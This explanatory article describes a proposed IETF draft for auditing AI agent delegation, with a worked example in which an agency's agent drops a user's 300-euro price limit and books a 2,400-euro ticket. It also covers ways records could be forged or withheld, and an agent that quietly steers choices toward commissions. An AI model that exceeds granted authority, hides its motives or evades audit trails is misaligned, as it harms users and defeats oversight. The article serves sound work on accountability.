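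An investigator can still use an agent's account to decide which records to check. If the agency's agent wrote that no economy seats were left, the investigator can check that against the airline's seat records for that minute, but those records won't show whether this was why the agent bought business class.

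## A proposed internet standard for auditing delegation

An investigator can check one company's account against another's only if both kept records and it is clear which records belong to the same job. A booking agency and an airline usually keep separate logs, in different formats and with no common reference number. Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose a common way to create and link such records. The current version of their draft dates from 7 September 2026. The records are meant for establishing afterwards what happened. Software might also be able to use them to stop an agent during a job, but that is outside the draft's scope.

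### Everyone records their own side

The design assumes that the agent is not trustworthy, because its behaviour is what an auditor wants to examine. The other participants therefore keep records too:

- The user's software records what the user asked for and approved.
- Each agent's side records what the agent did and what it delegated.
- Services and tools, such as an airline's booking system, record each request as it reached them, whatever the agent reports about it.

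Several parties hold the evidence, so none of them can rewrite all of it alone. If the agency's agent claims to have asked for an economy seat, the auditor can look up the request the airline received.

Most of the technical parts already exist, including OAuth for permissions and the WIMSE group's identifiers for programs. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a request for an IETF session on the subject, lists only one entirely new item, a data model for the records.

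*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave out the monitoring and focus on linking different companies' logs.

### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz start with four types:

- **Interaction records** cover conversations, including prompts, answers, approvals, refusals and exchanges between agents.
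- **Action records** cover calls to tools and services, captured at the point where they took effect.
- **Delegation records** state who gave authority to whom, with what scope and what constraints.
- **Authorization transition records** cover changes in permission, such as a first grant, an extra approval, a narrower scope, a revocation or an expiry.

Transition records are especially useful for long jobs. Suppose a purchasing agent runs for three weeks, and on day 10 its manager raises its limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros. An order for 3,000 euros is within its authority on day 12 but not on day 8. An auditor can work out which limit applied at any moment by reading the transition records in sequence. The guides to the agent products described earlier mention no such record.

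Each record also contains a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to the recorded one. Agents pass both on with their requests, for instance in the header of a web request or in an access token alongside the "act" claim. The records can then stay with whoever made them until an auditor needs them, and no central service has to monitor the job.

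The chain of delegation records is append-only, which means nobody may remove or reorder earlier actors. Parent identifiers help an auditor notice if someone does. If the airline's record names an agency record as its parent and the agency cannot produce it, a record is missing. But this check works only if a later record refers to the missing one. If the agency's agent also sent the user's passport number to a marketing firm and neither company recorded the transfer, the remaining records would not reveal the gap.

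An auditor could practice on the sample records in the draft, which all have the same trace identifier. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar event, using permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no other sample shows that the agent had this permission itself. At 10:02 the user approves writing to the calendar, and the record of that approval lists the earlier permission as read-only. Kühlewind and Birkholz use placeholder names and mean the samples to illustrate the format, probably not to tell one story. In a real run, an auditor would want to know why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it.

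### The flight, record by record

If the agency's agent treats the limit as a preference, simplified records for the flight might look like this.

```
int-1    INTERACTION, recorded by the user's software
         trace: trip-7    parent: none     time: 10:00:00
         text: "Book a cheap flight to Rome on Friday,
                300 euros at most"
```

auth-1   AUTHORIZATION TRANSITION, recorded by the user's software
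         trace: trip-7    parent: int-1    time: 10:00:05
         before: no permission
         after: flights.book, max_price 300

del-1    DELEGATION, recorded for the user's agent
         trace: trip-7    parent: auth-1   time: 10:00:20
         to: agency's agent
         scope: flights.book    constraint: max_price 300

del-2    DELEGATION, recorded for the agency's agent
         trace: trip-7    parent: del-1    time: 10:00:45
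         to: airline's agent
         scope: flights.book    constraint: preferred_price 300

int-2    INTERACTION, recorded by the airline
         trace: trip-7    parent: del-2    time: 10:00:46
         request received: flights.book, preferred_price 300

act-1    ACTION, recorded by the airline's booking system
         trace: trip-7    parent: int-2    time: 10:01:10
         result: business class, non-cancellable, 2,400 euros
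```

An auditor could proceed in four steps:

1. Ask the user, the agency and the airline for every record with the trace identifier trip-7.
2. Start at the ticket and follow the parent identifiers back to the user's request.
3. Compare the price at each step. It is a maximum in int-1, auth-1 and del-1, and a preference from del-2 onwards, so the limit disappeared at the agency's agent.
4. Look for a later transition record in which the user raised the limit. There is none, so the purchase exceeded what the user had allowed.

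This is much easier than finding a mistake in a long transcript, because the auditor only has to compare a few fields. But the limit needs its own field. If it appeared only in a sentence, somebody would have to interpret that sentence. The draft's sample delegation record has a place for constraints, but the only one it includes is an expiry time. The companies would also have to agree on what "max_price" means, including whether it covers baggage fees.

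The agency's own record is evidence against it here, and a dishonest agency might have written "max_price 300" in del-2 while sending the airline something else. The airline's record of what it received is therefore important:

| Agency's record of what it sent | Airline's record of what it received | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | A preference | The agency's agent dropped the limit |
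| A maximum | A maximum | The airline's side ignored the limit |
| A maximum | A preference | At least one record is wrong, or the request changed on the way |
| A preference | Missing | The agency's agent dropped the limit, by its own account |
| A maximum | Missing | Either company could be at fault |

In the last row, the user can prove that the limit reached the agency, provided the agency recorded receiving it or the user's agent got a signed reply. The auditor also has the ticket and the card payment, so the result is certain. But the auditor can't tell whether the agency sent the limit on. A copy of the request signed by the agency would show this, but the airline is the party most likely to have one. The auditor also can't tell whether any economy seats were left.

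Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option in which each agent has its own store of records and sends copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already use. The agency might then hold a copy of the airline's records from before the dispute began. An airline that wanted to hide something could still send no copy, or a false one.

### What was running, and what existed when

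A signature on del-2 proves which key signed it. The architecture also has two optional mechanisms for auditors, one to check whether the software that produced the record was genuine and another to check whether the agency rewrote the record after the customer complained.

**Attestation** is evidence about the system where a record originated, including what software was running and how it was configured. In the stronger forms, a protected part of the computer typically measures the software and signs the result. A separate verifier compares this evidence with the values it expects from genuine software and issues a verdict. In the weakest form, an agent or service vouches for itself. If no evidence is available, the record can include that fact, which is useful to an auditor.

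Suppose the agency had modified its recording software so that it always wrote "max_price 300", whatever the agent sent. Attestation could reveal the modification, but it would not reveal an accidental bug in the approved version or show that the agent had made a sensible decision.

A **transparency log** is an append-only public or shared list of signed statements. When the agency registers del-2, the log's operator returns a receipt that ties the record to a position in the list. If the agency changes "preferred" to "max" that evening, the new version will not match the receipt. A properly run log also cannot show one history to the user's auditor and another to the agency's. But if del-2 was false when the agency registered it, the log will preserve the false record.

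The two mechanisms can work together, since a company can register a record along with its attestation. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not consider a single verifier or log sufficient against every threat. When the stakes are high enough, they recommend checking the evidence against independent sources, registering records in several logs and confirming that the logs agree.

Two details in the draft leave some room for dishonesty. A company should register records before they leave its systems, or as soon as the network allows, so if an agent is offline for an hour, its operator has an hour to edit them. The draft also calls for registering only "consequential" records, without defining the word. The 2,400-euro ticket is plainly consequential, but the message that changed a maximum into a preference probably looked routine when the agency's agent sent it.

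### Who operates the recorder

An agent that keeps its own records can leave things out by mistake, because an attacker has taken it over, or because its operator wants them left out. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service that is separate from the user, agent or tool it records, and that signs the records with its own key.

Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, goes further and wants a small "governance kernel" to create and sign the records independently of both the agent and the company that runs it. The kernel would run in an environment with attestation, so that an auditor could check that nobody had tampered with it. A compromised agent could then not forge or suppress its audit trail. Sato has written a competing draft for such a kernel and so has a stake in this solution, but it addresses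 a real weakness.

Separation is also a matter of degree. If the recorder sees only what the agent reports, it will sign the agent's account even if that account is incomplete. The recorder is more useful at a point the agent cannot avoid, such as the gateway that all its requests pass through. If the agency pays for the recorder and can replace the firm that runs it, that firm may not be very independent.

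Kühlewind and Birkholz write that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but they also let the computer that hosts an agent do the recording, because this is simpler. In that case they rely on the transparency log to limit the damage. The log would reveal if the agency changed a record later, but not if it left one out from the start. Giving each agent its own store has the same drawback, and they acknowledge that it places more trust in whoever runs the agent.

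### Three problems the architecture does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three cases that are beyond their design.

A service may refuse to record what happened at its end. The last two rows of the table show what the user would lose if it did. The architecture has no penalty for refusing, so the pressure would have to come from contracts, regulators or customers who avoid airlines that keep no records. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that financial rules already require companies to be able to attribute transactions and show that someone authorized them, so banks may have more reason to cooperate than online shops.

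If the agency, the airline, the recorder and everyone else involved conspired, they could also produce a complete and consistent set of records for a false story. Such a conspiracy seems unlikely over one ticket. A more likely problem is that one large company supplies the user's agent, the recorder and the log, which leaves fewer independent parties to contradict it. The draft allows one organisation to hold several roles, though its requirements still apply to each of them.

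Finally, the architecture does not address alignment, meaning whether the model behind the agent tries to do what its users want. An agent could stay within every limit, have a perfect audit trail and still pick the flight that pays its developer the highest commission. Interaction records can include the model's written reasoning if the developer exposes it, but the agent might not mention the commission there.

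Kühlewind and Birkholz also report no prototype or measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how the architecture would work in practice. The draft leaves the exact formats to later documents. The flight needed six records, but a job with fifty sub-agents would need at least fifty delegation records, plus any records of what those sub-agents did.

### An audit trail is also a surveillance record

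A record that links what someone wanted to everything their agents did has uses far beyond refunds. Flanagan left the November IETF meeting worried that services could use such information to connect a person's activities in different parts of life. Even if a service doesn't need to know who an agent's user is, the information it exchanges with the agent to establish trust could identify that person.

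The references passed along a chain can also expose companies' secrets. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that they reveal that a larger job exists, roughly how big it is, who took part earlier and how the parts fit together. An airline might work out from the parent identifiers that the agency had asked three competitors first. They stress that this concern is not theoretical, because companies already trace requests through their software in a similar way, and the resulting data are routinely used to profile accounts and help attackers explore a system.

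They suggest several remedies, most of which make the auditor's work harder:

| What others could learn | Proposed remedy | What the auditor then needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a conversation | Register only its hash and keep the text elsewhere | The text, from whoever kept it |
| The data a tool returned | Refer to the data by hash, or encrypt them for a particular auditor | The data, or the right decryption key |
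| One user's activity at several services | Encrypt the chain's identifier, or use a different one for each service | The key, or a list that matches the identifiers |
| Who took part earlier in the chain | Replace the names with a code when a request leaves a company | The company's own list of what the codes mean |
| That an interaction took place at a certain time | None for records in a transparency log | Nothing more |

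Hashing a short record may not keep it secret, because the record is easy to guess. If the agency registered only the hash of "max_price 300", a competitor could hash the same record with every price from 1 to 5,000 euros and see which hash matched. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing it prevents this, as long as somebody keeps the value for the auditor.

Replacing names with codes protects business relationships but gives more power to the company that holds the list matching codes to names. If the user's complaint is about the agency, and only the agency can translate the codes, the auditor has to rely on the company under investigation. An outside party could hold a copy of the list, but that party would then have a valuable collection of other companies' secrets.

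Flanagan observes that agents may need to be identified for several reasons, including liability, security and better service, and that each reason calls for different facts. An airline selling a ticket needs to know that the agent has permission to buy it, while a user seeking a refund may need the whole chain. The user needs the chain only when something goes wrong, so most of the details could stay encrypted until then. Later guidance can settle how long companies should keep them, although the EU AI Act sets a minimum for some systems.

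### The debate at the IETF

The IETF often holds a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session to discuss whether a problem deserves its own working group. Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted the first version of their draft on 18 May 2026, four days before the deadline for requesting a session at the July meeting in Vienna. Kühlewind filed the request on the last day, listing Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents and estimating that about 100 people would attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its public history gives no reason.

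The draft charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May listed four products for the group: a description of the architecture, standards for the audit data, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and advice on deployment. The group would provide technical building blocks but would not write audit policies or compliance rules, so it could define how to record a price limit but not who has to record one.

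The most obvious objection was that the proposal overlaps with the work of existing groups. Thomas Fossati of the software organisation Linaro saw quite a lot of overlap with four of them: OAuth, WIMSE, RATS (which works on attestation) and SCITT (which works on transparency logs). He thought this was both good and bad, and advised showing the proposal to all four. The overlap is partly deliberate, since the point of the design is to reuse existing standards. But any of the four groups can delay an audit standard that depends on them, and two groups could define the same thing differently.

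This is most likely to happen with identity. In the same discussion, Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would assert their identities. Kühlewind answered that the group would rely on other groups for identifiers, and added a sentence to the charter to clarify that it would not define new ones. Brooks agreed, but wanted identifiers that anyone running a transparency log could use, and recommended a format from a draft of his own. By late August, WIMSE was adopting a draft on identity and authorization for AI agents, according to IETF comments (2026) on the charter of another proposed group.

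Sweeney (2026) raised a more practical problem. Many shops and marketplaces recognise customers by a browser cookie or a key instead of using OAuth, and a consumer's agent may have to deal with dozens of these sites. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that would work at them, and for guidance on how a delegation chain continues through them. Sweeney is building a product for this market, but the objection applies to the flight example, since an airline has no delegation to record if the agent logs in with the user's cookie.

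Kühlewind replied that the architecture should also work with other kinds of authorization, but that combining delegation chains was out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a group that wants to finish its work, but it leaves a gap at the sites where agents are most likely to impersonate their users. An agent could still send the trace identifier to those sites in a web header, but if a site ignores the header, nobody can reliably connect its log to the other logs.

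The session finally took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, from 14 to 20 November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three other speakers covered consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The largest block, 30 minutes, was for open discussion of the scope and charter. Ten minutes of questions to the room followed.

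It is not yet clear how attendees answered, and a show of hands at such a session is not binding. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a July session on a related proposal, state that participants still have to confirm any consensus on the mailing list. The auditing architecture remains an individual draft, which expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz renew it.
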